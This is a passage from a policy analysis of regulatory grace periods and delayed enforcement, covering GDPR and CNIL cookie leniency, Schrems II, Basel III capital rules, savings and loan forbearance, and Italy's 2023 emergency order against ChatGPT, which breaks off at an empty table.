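EU legislators wrote a two-year delay into the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations handle information about identifiable people. It entered into force on 24 May 2016 and applied from 25 May 2018. Unlike insurers facing Solvency II, firms had a final text to prepare from, and they did not have to wait for ESMA or anyone else to build a database. The GDPR kept most of the principles of the 1995 directive it replaced. It added duties such as assessing the impact of risky projects and reporting data breaches, and it raised the maximum fine to €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission justified the two-year transition by saying that some of the changes would require considerable adjustments.

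### Guidance first, then conditional leniency

National data protection authorities spent the two years writing guidance through the Article 29 Working Party, their joint advisory group, which became the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) in 2018. The guidance covered data protection officers, impact assessments, profiling, breach reports and the right to move one's data to another service. The group did not adopt its final guidelines on consent, which mattered most to online advertisers, until 10 April 2018, about six weeks before the GDPR applied.

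Demand for help was heavy. The legal helpline of the CNIL, the French data protection authority, took 67,128 calls in 2017, according to the CNIL's *Présentation du 38ème Rapport d'activité 2017 et des enjeux 2018* (2018). The CNIL estimated that at least 80,000 French organisations would need a data protection officer, but only 18,800 had appointed someone to the optional role that preceded it. Governments were also late. In January 2018, only Austria and Germany had adapted their national laws to the GDPR.

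The CNIL then told firms that in the first months it would check the old principles, such as keeping data secure and not holding it too long, as strictly as before, while inspections of the new duties would mainly help organisations learn. Under the CNIL's conditions, reproduced on the Swiss site datenrecht.ch, an organisation that acted in good faith, was already working towards compliance and cooperated with the CNIL would not normally face sanction proceedings over the new duties. Privacy Laws & Business' *CNIL flexible on enforcement of new obligations for first months* called this a period of grace, though the CNIL gave no end date beyond "the first months".

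Elizabeth Denham, then Britain's Information Commissioner, said in December 2017 that there would be no grace period, because firms had already had two years to prepare. She added that her office would consider whether a firm had reported its own failings, engaged with officials and could show that it had proper arrangements in place. A firm making an effort could therefore expect much the same treatment from her office as from France's CNIL. The French approach was more useful because firms could tell which breaches the CNIL would still punish, whereas the FCA's test of "sufficient steps" under MiFID II had left them to guess.

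### Enforcement in numbers

In 2018, the year the GDPR began to apply, the CNIL received a record 11,077 complaints, over 32 per cent more than in 2017. The number of sanctions it issued fell from 14 to 11 over the same period (CNIL, 2019).

On 21 January 2019, the CNIL imposed the first large fine, €50 million on Google. It was acting on complaints filed in the GDPR's first days by noyb, a campaign group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, and La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights association. The CNIL found that Google had scattered essential information across several documents and had not obtained valid consent to personalised advertising, partly because it used a pre-ticked box. The CNIL's leniency did not cover these breaches because the principles of transparency and a lawful basis predated the GDPR.

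Every January, the law firm DLA Piper adds up published fines across the European Economic Area and Britain. Its *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey* (2025) reports about €1.2 billion for 2024. Its *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) reports about the same for 2025 and a total of €7.1 billion since May 2018. The series below also includes figures from the firm's earlier surveys.

| Survey period (each year starts in late January) | Fines |
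| --- | --- |
| May 2018 to January 2020 | €114 million |
| 2020 | €158.5 million |
| 2021 | about €1.1 billion |
| 2022 | about €1.6 billion |
| 2023 | about €1.8 billion |
| 2024 | about €1.2 billion |
| 2025 | about €1.2 billion |

A few large fines account for much of these totals. Luxembourg's €746 million fine on Amazon and Ireland's €225 million fine on WhatsApp make up nearly nine tenths of the 2021 total, and Ireland's €1.2 billion fine on Meta makes up about two thirds of the 2023 total. DLA Piper found that big technology companies received nine of the ten largest fines and that Ireland imposed eight of them. The series therefore mostly reflects when Ireland finished its cases and is a poor guide to what an ordinary firm could expect. It also includes fines that companies may have appealed, and the French figures may include cookie fines imposed under a different law.

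The number of smaller cases grew more steadily. Marie-Laure Denis, the CNIL's president, reported a rise from 11 sanctions to 42 over about five years (*Réponses de Marie-Laure Denis au questionnaire*). The CNIL issued 87 in 2024, most under a simplified procedure introduced in 2022 that caps fines at €20,000.

### Why the start was slow

The four complaints that noyb filed on 25 May 2018, the first day the GDPR applied, come close to a controlled comparison of regulators. All four argued that a large service had forced its users to agree to new terms. The one about Google's Android went to the CNIL, the French regulator, and those about Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp ended up in Ireland.

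The complaints about Facebook and Instagram went to Ireland because of the GDPR's "one-stop shop". A company that operates in several EU countries answers mainly to the authority where it has its main establishment, which for Meta is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. This lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. They can object, and the EDPB settles any dispute the authorities cannot resolve. The CNIL could act alone against Google because Google's Irish office did not yet make the decisions about the data in question. The CNIL took eight months, while Ireland announced its decisions on Facebook and Instagram in January 2023, more than four and a half years after the complaints.

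Disagreement explains part of that time. The Irish authority accepted Meta's argument that it could process data for personalised advertising because its contract with users required it, but the EDPB overruled the Irish authority. Ireland then fined Meta €390 million, far more than it had first proposed. The GDPR also set no deadline for a lead authority to produce a draft decision, so one national regulator controlled the pace of an investigation and the others could do little to speed it up. In December 2020, Ireland fined Twitter €450,000, its first decision against a large technology company under the one-stop shop.

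Staff shortages made matters worse but were not the main cause. At the end of 2018, the Irish authority had about 110 staff for a workload that included most of Silicon Valley. Nerbonne's *La Cnil accompagne les professionnels dans leur mise en conformité* puts the CNIL's staff at about 200 and the British authority's at more than 600. Yet the British regulator has imposed only £65 million in fines since 2018, according to Decision Marketing's *ICO inaction exposed again as EU GDPR fines top €7bn*. Britain hosted fewer multinationals' EU headquarters and has since left the EU, but its regulator also chose restraint. It announced a £183 million fine on British Airways in 2019 and reduced it to £20 million the following year.

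Announced leniency is the weakest explanation for slow enforcement. It covered only the new duties and the first months, while the cases that dragged on concerned consent, lawful basis and transfers abroad, all issues that predated the GDPR. The European Parliament made a similar diagnosis in a March 2021 resolution, criticising the Irish authority for closing most cases with a settlement and complaining that cases sent to Ireland in 2018 had not even reached a draft decision.

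### Deadlines for regulators

The Commission proposed procedural rules for cross-border cases in July 2023, and negotiators agreed on them in June 2025 (European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules relating to the enforcement*). The resulting Regulation (EU) 2025/2518 entered into force on 1 January 2026. McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* attributes delays in these cases to differences in procedure and approach between national authorities, which the new rules are meant to reduce.

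A lead authority will have three months to send the other authorities a summary of the main issues. heise online's *GDPR* gives the overall limits as 12 months for a simple case and 15 months for a normal one, with one extension of up to 12 months for the most complex. These limits apply only up to the draft decision, so objections and a dispute before the EDPB can still lengthen a case.

A recital in the European Parliament and Council's regulation *laying down additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025) provides that an authority may still take a step after its deadline, and that lateness does not invalidate the step or the final decision. This is sensible, since otherwise a company could escape a fine by dragging out its own case. Other rules put pressure on slow regulators. If another authority has warned that people's rights need urgent protection,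 and the lead authority then extends its deadline and misses it, the other authority can more easily take emergency measures itself. Courts must also consider procedural delays when someone sues an authority for failing to handle a complaint.

The rules cover only cases opened or complaints lodged after 2 April 2027, according to Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement*. By then the GDPR will have applied for almost nine years.

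### Cookies: a stalled bill and an older law

A cookie is a small file that a website stores on a visitor's device, and advertisers use cookies to follow people from site to site. The ePrivacy Directive of 2002, as amended in 2009, requires the visitor's consent for any cookie that the service does not strictly need. The directive takes its definition of consent from general data protection law, so the standard for cookies rose on 25 May 2018, when the GDPR began to require "a clear affirmative action", even though the cookie rule itself did not change.

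In January 2017 the Commission proposed an ePrivacy Regulation to replace the directive from the same date that the GDPR would apply. Parliament settled its position that October, but the member states argued for years over advertising and access to communications data and did not settle theirs until February 2021. Talks between the two then stalled. In February 2025 the Commission marked the proposal for withdrawal because it foresaw no agreement and thought the text outdated. That November it proposed moving the cookie rules into the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws.

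Regulators were therefore left with a 2002 directive, a 2018 definition of consent and a bill that might soon replace the rule. The CNIL was in a worse position because of its own 2013 recommendation, which accepted that visitors consented to cookies if they saw a banner and kept browsing. That reading was incompatible with the GDPR, but the CNIL left the recommendation in place for more than a year after the GDPR began to apply.

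The CNIL changed course with new guidelines dated 4 July 2019. They repealed the 2013 text, stated that scrolling or continuing to browse was not consent, and required website operators to be able to prove consent (CNIL's *Cookies and other tracking devices*). The CNIL planned to consult the industry and campaigners on a practical recommendation, publish it in early 2020, and give firms six more months to adapt. Until then, it would not sanction a site for treating continued browsing as consent.

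### The Conseil d'État's ruling

On 29 July 2019, La Quadrature du Net and Caliopen, another digital rights association, asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul the CNIL's decision to tolerate an unlawful practice for about a year. In August, the court refused to suspend the plan while it considered the case (MLex's *French web publishers relieved as top court rejects activist push* (2019)). On 1 October, in the German case *Planet49*, the EU's Court of Justice held that a box ticked in advance was not valid consent to cookies, confirming how strict the law was. On 16 October, the Conseil d'État (2019) ruled for the CNIL.

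The CNIL had first argued that nobody could challenge the plan, which it had announced only in press releases. The court disagreed because the plan publicly stated how the CNIL would use its powers, aimed to influence operators' behaviour, and was likely to have notable effects on operators and users. The two associations could sue because they existed to defend privacy and freedom online.

On the merits, the court found that the CNIL had wide discretion, above all over sanctions. The CNIL could weigh a breach's seriousness, timing and context, along with all the public interests it was responsible for protecting. It could also publish the approach it had chosen. French law provides that the CNIL "may" impose sanctions, whereas the Maryland e-cigarette ruling had depended on the word "shall".

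The court then asked only whether the CNIL had made a manifest error of assessment, a light standard that a regulator fails when its judgment is plainly unreasonable. It found none. The delay was meant to get every operator to comply by the summer of 2020, and operators needed time to develop new technical ways of asking for consent. During the delay, the CNIL also kept checking compliance with the other cookie rules, which required sites to obtain consent before placing cookies, let people use the service if they refused, and offer an easy way to withdraw consent.

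The associations' last argument rested on the fundamental rights to privacy and data protection. The court answered that the CNIL could still punish particularly serious violations, and that sanctions would not have sped up compliance. It relied heavily on this second claim but gave little evidence for it. A large fine on one well-known publisher might well have pushed others to comply faster. The court seems to have assumed that operators could not comply sooner, when many had merely found the old banners more profitable.

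A commentary in a French law review, *Ne pas sanctionner, c'est encore administrer* (2019), calls the court's analysis contestable. Its main objection is that EU legislators had already allowed two years for adaptation, so the CNIL had in effect extended their deadline on its own initiative. It adds that a grace period deprives some people of protections under EU law, and that the parties do not seem to have argued the case on this ground. The ruling has a gap because the Conseil d'État tested the plan against fundamental rights but did not consider whether a national regulator may postpone the effect of an EU regulation.

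The CNIL's best defence of the grace period was its own 2013 recommendation. Firms that had followed it were doing what their regulator had told them to do, and fining them the day after its repeal would have been hard to justify. This supports a few months' grace for sites that had relied on the recommendation, but it does not explain why the CNIL started the period only in 2019 or why new sites, which had never relied on the old text, should have benefited.

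### The deadline moves, and the fines begin

The CNIL had tied the end of the period to a document it had yet to write, so the date moved when the document was late. The pandemic and a dispute over the CNIL's guidelines both delayed it. Trade associations had challenged the guidelines from the opposite side, and on 19 June 2020 the Conseil d'État (2020) struck out their general ban on "cookie walls", which block visitors who refuse tracking. The court held that the CNIL could not create such a ban through non-binding guidance. The law firm Osborne Clarke reported that the court upheld most of the rest, including the rule that refusing must be as easy as accepting. Under the two rulings, the CNIL could delay enforcing a duty by press release but could not add a duty through guidelines.

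The CNIL adopted revised guidelines and the recommendation on 17 September 2020 and gave firms until 31 March 2021 to comply. The court had approved the grace period on the basis of a summer 2020 deadline, but the period lasted some 20 months from the first announcement and ended nearly three years after the GDPR began to apply. Nobody went back to court to challenge whether the longer period was still reasonable.

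The CNIL kept its promise to enforce everything else. In December 2020, during the grace period, it fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million for placing advertising cookies before visitors had made any choice. In May 2021, soon after the deadline, it sent about 20 organisations formal notices, which order a firm to comply by a set date. It had sent around 90 by the end of the year. It later fined the largest companies.

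| Decision | Company | Fine | Main fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2020 | Google | €100 million | Cookies placed before consent |
| December 2020 | Amazon | €35 million | Cookies placed before consent |
| December 2021 | Google | €150 million | Refusing took more clicks than accepting |
| December 2021 | Facebook | €60 million | Refusing took more clicks than accepting |
| December 2022 | Microsoft | €60 million | Cookies without consent, and no easy way to refuse |
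| September 2025 | Google | €325 million | Cookies at account creation, and advertisements among Gmail messages |
| September 2025 | Shein | €150 million | Cookies placed before consent or despite refusal |

The CNIL could bring these cases itself because the GDPR's one-stop shop does not cover the ePrivacy Directive, as the Conseil d'État confirmed in January 2022. The stalled ePrivacy Regulation would have extended the one-stop shop to cookies, making Ireland's regulator the lead authority for most of these companies. Because the regulation failed, France kept the older law and had unusual freedom to enforce it.

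The CNIL found that the share of popular sites placing more than six third-party cookies on arrival fell from 24 per cent in January 2021 to 12 per cent in August 2024, which is some evidence that sites changed. But browsers also began blocking such cookies in those years, and the first measurement came late in the grace period, so the figures don't show how much of the fall was due to the extra time and how much to the fines.

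### No grace period after *Schrems II*

EU authorities had dealt differently with another sudden change in the law. Firms need a legal basis to send personal data out of the EU, and many that sent it to the United States relied on an EU–US arrangement. The Court of Justice struck down the first such arrangement, Safe Harbour, on 6 October 2015, after a complaint by Schrems against Facebook. In a joint statement, published by Luxembourg's authority as *Transfer of personal data to the USA* (CNPD, 2015), the national authorities said that transfers still relying on Safe Harbour were unlawful. But they threatened coordinated enforcement only if governments had found no solution by the end of January 2016. About 4,000 companies had relied on Safe Harbour, and IT Pro's *EU throws US data transfers into doubt* described the interval as a three-month grace period, which the authorities then declined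 to extend. Hamburg's regulator fined three companies that June, none more than €11,000.

The Court struck down the replacement, Privacy Shield, in a second *Schrems* case on 16 July 2020. A week later, the EDPB's *Frequently Asked Questions on the judgment of the Court of Justice* (2020) ruled out a grace period this time, because the Court had annulled the arrangement without using its power to keep its effects in place temporarily. The judgment also required national authorities to suspend or prohibit transfers that they found inadequately protected, which left them less choice than the CNIL had over cookie fines. Britain, still applying EU law until the end of that year, took a different approach. Its regulator told firms already using Privacy Shield to continue until it issued new guidance, and told others not to start (Lewis Silkin's *EDPB doubles down on Schrems II*).

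Despite the EDPB's refusal, enforcement was slow. The EDPB told firms to assess each transfer and add protections where needed, but it was still working out what those protections could be and did not finalise its advice until June 2021. The CNIL issued its first orders over transfers through Google Analytics in February 2022. Ireland's decision on Meta came in May 2023, almost three years after the judgment, with the €1.2 billion fine and an order to suspend transfers within five months. Firms had received far more time than the CNIL gave on cookies, but without conditions or a deadline. The Commission approved a third arrangement with the United States in July 2023, before the five months were up, and Meta never had to suspend its transfers.

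## Basel bank capital rules: repeated delay across jurisdictions

International bank capital standards start as non-binding agreements between officials, which each jurisdiction must then turn into law. They can therefore take effect at different times in different places, whereas the Court of Justice's ruling against Privacy Shield changed the law for every EU authority on the same day. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, writes the standards at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Switzerland. On 7 December 2017 the Committee's oversight body endorsed the last part of Basel III, the rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Its chairman, Mario Draghi, said in BIS's *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms* (2017) that the package "completes the global reform of the regulatory framework".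 It was due to start in January 2022. Nearly five years after that date, the EU applies most of the package, Britain is about to begin, and the United States has yet to adopt it.

### Risk-weighted assets and the output floor

A bank's capital is mainly its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or other creditors lose anything. Supervisors measure it against the bank's risk-weighted assets, which the bank calculates by multiplying each asset by a percentage that reflects its risk. €100 million of safe government bonds may count as zero, while a €100 million loan to a company with no credit rating usually counts in full. Capital must equal at least 8 per cent of the risk-weighted total, with further buffers required above that minimum.

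Banks can take the percentages from a standard table or, with their supervisor's permission, work them out from their own loan records. These internal models should measure risk more accurately, but BIS officials noted that banks have an incentive to minimise the result, and that nobody can reliably model some assets, such as loans that rarely default. The 2017 package therefore added an output floor, which prevents a bank's risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5 per cent of the figure from the standard table. A&O Shearman's *Basel III finally finalized* reported that the floor was expected to constrain a fifth of banks, many of them European. Forvis Mazars' *The Basel Committee finalises the Basel III agreements* put the rise in European banks' capital requirements at 12.9 per cent.

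Suppose a bank's own models give it risk-weighted assets of €60 billion and the standard table gives €100 billion.

| Output floor | Lowest figure the floor allows | Risk-weighted assets the bank must use | Minimum capital at 8 per cent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | €60 billion | €4.8 billion |
| 50 per cent | €50 billion | €60 billion | €4.8 billion |
| 72.5 per cent | €72.5 billion | €72.5 billion | €5.8 billion |

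A 50 per cent floor does not affect this bank, because its models already give a higher figure, but the full floor requires it to hold €1 billion of extra capital.

Under the Basel timetable, the floor starts at 50 per cent and rises each year through 55, 60, 65 and 70 to 72.5 per cent. This bank first needs more capital in the year of the 65 per cent step. If legislators delay the schedule by a year, the bank can hold €0.4 billion less capital in that year, €0.4 billion less in the next and €0.2 billion less in the year after. Together, these reductions equal €1 billion less capital for one year. If shareholders expect a return seven percentage points above the interest the bank pays on its debt, the delay is worth about €70 million. Some economists would estimate less, because shareholders in a better-capitalised bank bear less risk and should accept a smaller return. The same €1 billion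 could also support €12.5 billion of extra risk-weighted lending. Banks therefore gain from a delay even if the rule takes effect unchanged.

### How the dates moved

In January 2016 the Committee adopted the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, which sets how much capital banks must hold against losses on the shares, bonds and derivatives they keep for trading. Members were to apply these rules from 2019, but the 2017 agreement moved the date to 2022. In March 2020 the Committee's oversight body postponed the whole package by a year, to January 2023, so that banks and supervisors could deal with the pandemic. That date applied to every jurisdiction, but each later chose its own.

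EU legislators set 1 January 2025 as the start date for the final Basel III rules and kept to it for everything except the trading-book rules. The EU's output floor reaches 72.5 per cent in 2030, with concessions for low-risk mortgages and loans to unrated companies until the end of 2032.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) first proposed a start date of January 2025, then moved it to July 2025, January 2026 and finally January 2027. It published the final rules in *PS1/26* (2026) on 20 January. A&O Shearman's *UK PRA final policy on implementation of Basel 3.1 standards* (2026) notes that banks wanting to use internal models for trading risk must wait a further year, until January 2028. But the PRA did not move the end of the output floor's phase-in. The full floor still applies from 2030, so British banks start at 60 per cent and climb faster. The bank in the example gained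 nothing on the output floor from these delays, because a floor of 60 per cent or lower does not affect it. A regulator that must delay the start of a rule can avoid giving away much by keeping the end date.

The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency proposed the US version in July 2023. It would have raised the highest-quality capital that large banks must hold by about 16 per cent in aggregate, phased in over three years from July 2025. Banks campaigned against it. In September 2024 Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, outlined a milder version, but the agencies finalised neither. In March 2026 they issued three new proposals. These rescinded the 2023 plan, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026).

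Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules* (2026) reported that the new proposals would cut that capital by 4.8 per cent in aggregate at the biggest banks. The part that implements Basel III would raise it slightly, but other changes, including a lower surcharge for the largest banks, would outweigh the rise. The 16 and 4.8 per cent figures cover different sets of rules, so only their direction is comparable, and it reversed from an increase to a cut. During the delay, both the officials in charge and the contents of the rule changed. Barr, still a Fed governor, called the cuts "unnecessary and unwise".

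The proposal also lacked a start date. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, explained that banks' risk teams would struggle to get the money and staff to begin without one. Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*, reported that Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor, expected a vote on final rules by the end of the year, and Gayed (2026), in *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*, put the vote on 10 December.

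| At the end of 2026 | Main rules, including any output floor | Trading-book rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU | In force since January 2025; full floor in 2030 | Due in January 2027, with relief that cancels capital increases until the end of 2029 |
| Britain | Due in January 2027; full floor in 2030 | Due in January 2027; internal models from January 2028 |
| United States | Fed vote scheduled for 10 December; no output floor in the proposal | Part of the same proposal |

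### Each jurisdiction waits for the others

EU legislators had expected other countries to be late. If foreign regulators deviated significantly from the Basel standard, the Commission could postpone the start of the trading-book rules by up to two years and make temporary changes to them for up to three. Unlike ESMA when it relaxed the rule on client identifiers, the Commission had explicit legal authority to give relief.

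The Commission used one year of delay in July 2024 and the other in June 2025. It explained in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) that, at the time of the first delay, Canada and Japan had already applied the trading-book rules, but the United States had not and gave no clear indication of when or how it would. In January 2025 the PRA also cited uncertainty about the US timetable when it put off its own start to 2027. Devasabai (2026) reported in *BoE's Bailey expects global consensus on FRTB internal models* that British officials were reviewing the American and EU proposals before finalising their rules on internal models. American critics of the 2023 plan had argued that it would weaken US banks against foreign rivals. Even Canada, which had moved early, halted increases to its output floor in February 2025, leaving it at 67.5 per cent,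 because other countries were behind.

By 2026 the Commission had used up its power to postpone the trading-book rules, so it changed them temporarily instead. Under the act it adopted on 4 June, the rules apply from January 2027, but a bank whose capital requirement would rise may apply a multiplier that brings it back down. The bank recalculates the multiplier every three months by comparing its requirements under the new and old rules. AFME, which represents banks active in European financial markets, welcomed a multiplier that "effectively offsets increases" until 2029. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026) treated the act as another delay. Parliament and the member states had until early December to object.

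Reuters' description is fair for capital but not for preparation, because banks must build the systems and run the new calculation even if they hold no more capital. This gives supervisors three years of working data. The ESMA relief on identifiers also had this benefit. The gain is only partial, though. *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) reported in October that the capital relief had done little to encourage European banks to use internal models for trading risk.

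Delay also made the rules harder to apply. A bank may model a risk only if it can find enough real prices for it, and most banks would buy this data from specialist firms. The Commission observed that these firms had developed few products because so few banks worldwide had adopted the new models. It then relaxed the data requirement, partly for that reason.

The argument about fair competition has some force for trading, since a client in Frankfurt can easily buy a derivative from a bank in New York, but it is weaker for the output floor. American law has long required the largest US banks to calculate their capital both with internal models and with a standard table, and to meet the stricter result, which is in effect a floor of 100 per cent of the US table. The March 2026 proposal drops this floor because it also abolishes internal models for credit risk (Federal Reserve, *Proposals to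 Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework*, 2026). European banks that object to having a floor when their American rivals have none would still be able to use the internal models that the floor limits.

The EU is now moving from temporary relief to permanent changes in its rules. In May, Wilkes (2026) reported in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* that the Commission wanted to match the United States. In *Europe's next chore*, Wilkes (2026) described the difficult decisions Brussels faced after the United States rejected the floor. In December, the Commission was still settling the details of its trading-book reforms (Wilkes, 2026, *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*).

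### The no-action letter on the trading book

Postponing one part of a package can leave the other parts unworkable. Banks divide their assets between a trading book and a banking book, which holds loans and other assets they mean to keep, and calculate capital differently for each. Before 2008, many banks held hard-to-sell credit products in the trading book, where requirements were lower, so the Basel reform tightened the tests for which assets belong in each book. The Commission had the power to postpone the new capital calculation but not these tests. From January 2025, banks would have had to sort their assets under the new tests while calculating capital with rules written for the old ones.

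On 12 August 2024 the European Banking Authority used its 2019 power to issue a no-action letter, advising supervisors not to prioritise enforcement of the new boundary while the trading-book rules were on hold. It had written a similar letter in February 2023, when an earlier version of the boundary was about to apply ahead of its capital rules. This is among the least troubling uses of forbearance, because the conflict came from the legislators' own drafting and banks that kept the old boundary also kept its capital rules, so they gained no obvious windfall. The drawback is that the reason for the letter lasted as long as the Commission's postponement, and the Commission postponed the rules again ten months later. In its 2026 act, the Commission again promises guidance from the banking agency on how the boundary should work in the meantime.

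### Add-ons and stress tests in place of the law

Supervisors could act on weak models before the output floor applied, because a power known as Pillar 2 already let them require more capital from an individual bank when they think the general rules understate its risk. In the example, a supervisor who wanted €5.8 billion before the floor applied could raise the bank's requirement from 8 per cent to about 9.7 per cent of its €60 billion. When the floor takes effect, the supervisor must remove that add-on. Otherwise the bank would need 9.7 per cent of €72.5 billion, about €7 billion, and would have to hold extra capital twice for the same weakness. EU legislators anticipated this and told supervisors to review a bank's add-on once the floor starts to bind.

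Between 2016 and 2021, European Central Bank inspectors reviewed internal models at 65 banks. The corrections they ordered raised the risk-weighted assets calculated with those models by about 12 per cent, or €275 billion. Reviewing models one by one takes more work than setting a floor and is less visible to outsiders, but the reviews took effect years before any floor did.

In Britain, the PRA is revising its capital add-ons, and the changes are due to take effect on the same day as the Basel rules. *Pillar 2A Phase 1* (Pithia and Ebienang) describes new add-ons in two areas where the PRA believes the basic rules still understate risk. The combined effect varies from bank to bank. *UK banks face divergent Basel 3.1 capital outcomes* (Mok, 2026) reported that higher risk-weighted assets could cancel out the relief Barclays gets on its add-on, while Lloyds expected to gain on both counts.

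While the Basel proposal stalled, American supervisors relied on stress tests to support capital levels. Each year the Fed estimates how much capital every large bank would lose in a severe recession, and since 2020 it has used the estimate to set a binding capital requirement for that bank. The Fed designed the models and scenarios behind these estimates largely on its own. In December 2024 bank trade groups sued, arguing that it should have opened them to public comment. Their case resembles the health groups' challenge to the FDA's e-cigarette policy, except that the regulated industry brought this one and wanted less regulation.

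The Fed had already announced changes to its stress test, and in June 2026 it kept each bank's stress requirement unchanged while it worked on them (Campbell (2026), *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*). In September its governors voted 6–1 to seek comment on the models and scenarios every year and to average results over two years (Campbell (2026), *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). American officials were thus revising the stress test in the same year as the law it had stood in for. Officials who can create a requirement by discretion can also reduce it, and a bank's competitors or customers have few means of stopping them.

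### Monitoring by publicity

The Basel Committee can't fine a member or take it to court. Since 2012 it has published a record of which members have adopted each standard, and has sent teams of officials from other jurisdictions to grade members' laws. In December 2014 it graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", its second-lowest mark, partly because they let banks hold less capital against loans to small companies. EU legislators kept this discount and widened it in 2019.

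Publicity has not made jurisdictions meet their deadlines either. Everyone can see which ones are late, but the Commission and the PRA cited others' delays to justify their own. EU law even requires the Commission to monitor foreign progress so that it can decide whether to grant relief. Public monitoring works only if late members mind the criticism more than they value the advantage of delay.

### Evidence that banks prepare early

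To track how ready banks were, the Committee also collected confidential figures twice a year from about 100 large international banks. It calculated how much capital they would lack if the earlier part of Basel III, agreed in 2010, applied in full immediately rather than in January 2019 as scheduled. The banks' combined shortfall in the highest-quality capital fell from about €486 billion in mid-2011 to €115 billion at the end of 2012 and €15 billion at the end of 2013, so they had closed almost the whole gap five years before the deadline.

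Banks faced other pressures besides the distant deadline. European authorities ordered a recapitalisation in 2011, the Fed ran stress tests, and investors were nervous about thinly capitalised banks. Some banks also closed part of the gap by shrinking their risk-weighted assets. The figures have no comparison group, so they cannot separate these causes. They do show that a long transition need not delay compliance when the target is final and anyone can calculate how far a bank is from meeting it. Few other industries have such a measure. Investors can compare banks' capital ratios, but they have no equivalent measure of how well AI developers manage the risks of their models.

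### Evidence on forbearance

The American savings and loan crisis is the best-known case of bank forbearance. Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took short-term deposits and made long-term mortgages at fixed rates, and many became insolvent when interest rates rose sharply around 1980. Their regulator cut the minimum capital requirement from 5 per cent to 3 per cent by 1982 and relaxed its accounting rules, which let insolvent thrifts stay open. The regulator's deposit insurance fund did not have enough money to close them all. Owners who had lost their own stake then had a strong incentive to take big risks, because they would keep any gains and the insurance fund would cover the losses.

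In 1991 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that failing to close each thrift when it first became insolvent on its books had roughly doubled the government's bill, adding about $66 billion in 1990 dollars. The economists George Benston and Mike Carhill argued that the early forbearance had worked for many of the thrifts that high interest rates had made insolvent, because rates then fell. Both calculations depend on assumptions about what would have happened otherwise, and they partly concern different years. Waiting for interest rates to fall was a reasonable bet in 1982, but it made much less sense later, when thrifts had lost money on bad property loans that lower rates could not recover.

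Congress responded in 1991 by removing some of the discretion. Under a system called prompt corrective action, a regulator must take set steps when a bank's capital falls below certain levels.

The lesson about gambling applies to any industry in which owners keep the gains and outsiders bear much of the loss. Frontier AI developers partly fit that description, since a company could not pay for the worst harms people fear from its models. But the thrifts gambled because they were already insolvent, and a well-funded developer is not. Examiners could also at least find the thrifts' losses in the accounts.

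Those studies could not observe the same firm under both a lenient and a strict regulator. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) does this for American banks. Many banks with a state charter have a state and a federal supervisor who take turns examining them every 12 or 18 months. The schedule is set in advance, so neither the bank nor the supervisors choose who comes next. Both supervisors apply the same rules and rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5. Any systematic difference between consecutive ratings of the same bank must therefore come largely from the supervisors.

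The four economists found that, from 1996 to 2011, federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and that state examiners partly reversed the downgrades at their next examination. After federal examinations, banks reported more bad loans and held more capital, and their returns fell. The gap between federal and state ratings was wider in some states than in others. States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures, and their banks were slower to repay government aid.

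The rotation provides convincing evidence of the difference in strictness. The evidence for a link to failures is weaker because it compares whole states, which differ in much besides their supervisors. The economists found that the difference in strictness arose because state officials gave more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, had fewer resources. They found no support for the idea that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of a job.

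This result applies more widely than those of the thrift studies because it does not depend on insolvency or deposit insurance. It is directly relevant to laws that several authorities enforce in parallel, such as the GDPR, under which Ireland supervises companies that matter greatly to its economy. The AI Act provides a single EU supervisor for general-purpose models, which removes the differences between national enforcers, but that supervisor could still consider how the industry it oversees is doing.

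## Data protection authorities and AI chatbots before the AI Act

When ChatGPT spread across Europe in early 2023, legislators were still negotiating the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in April 2021, and the Act's single supervisor did not yet exist. National data protection authorities, however, could already use the GDPR. It applied to chatbots because developers train them on web pages and posts full of information about identifiable people, and because a chatbot can produce false statements about a real person. The GDPR lets an authority demand information from a company and order it to change or stop its use of personal data.

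### Italy: an emergency order with nine conditions

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' data to other users. Ten days later the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued an emergency order limiting OpenAI's use of data about people in Italy. The grounds included inaccurate answers about people and the lack of any age check on a service meant for users over 13 (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755*, 2024). The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company had 20 days to reply, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

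OpenAI responded by blocking all users in Italy. On 3 April it offered to meet the Garante, and the two met by video two days later. By 7 April OpenAI had asked the Garante to lift the order. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine measures, seven of which OpenAI had to complete before the service could return.

| Deadline | What OpenAI had to do |
| --- | --- |
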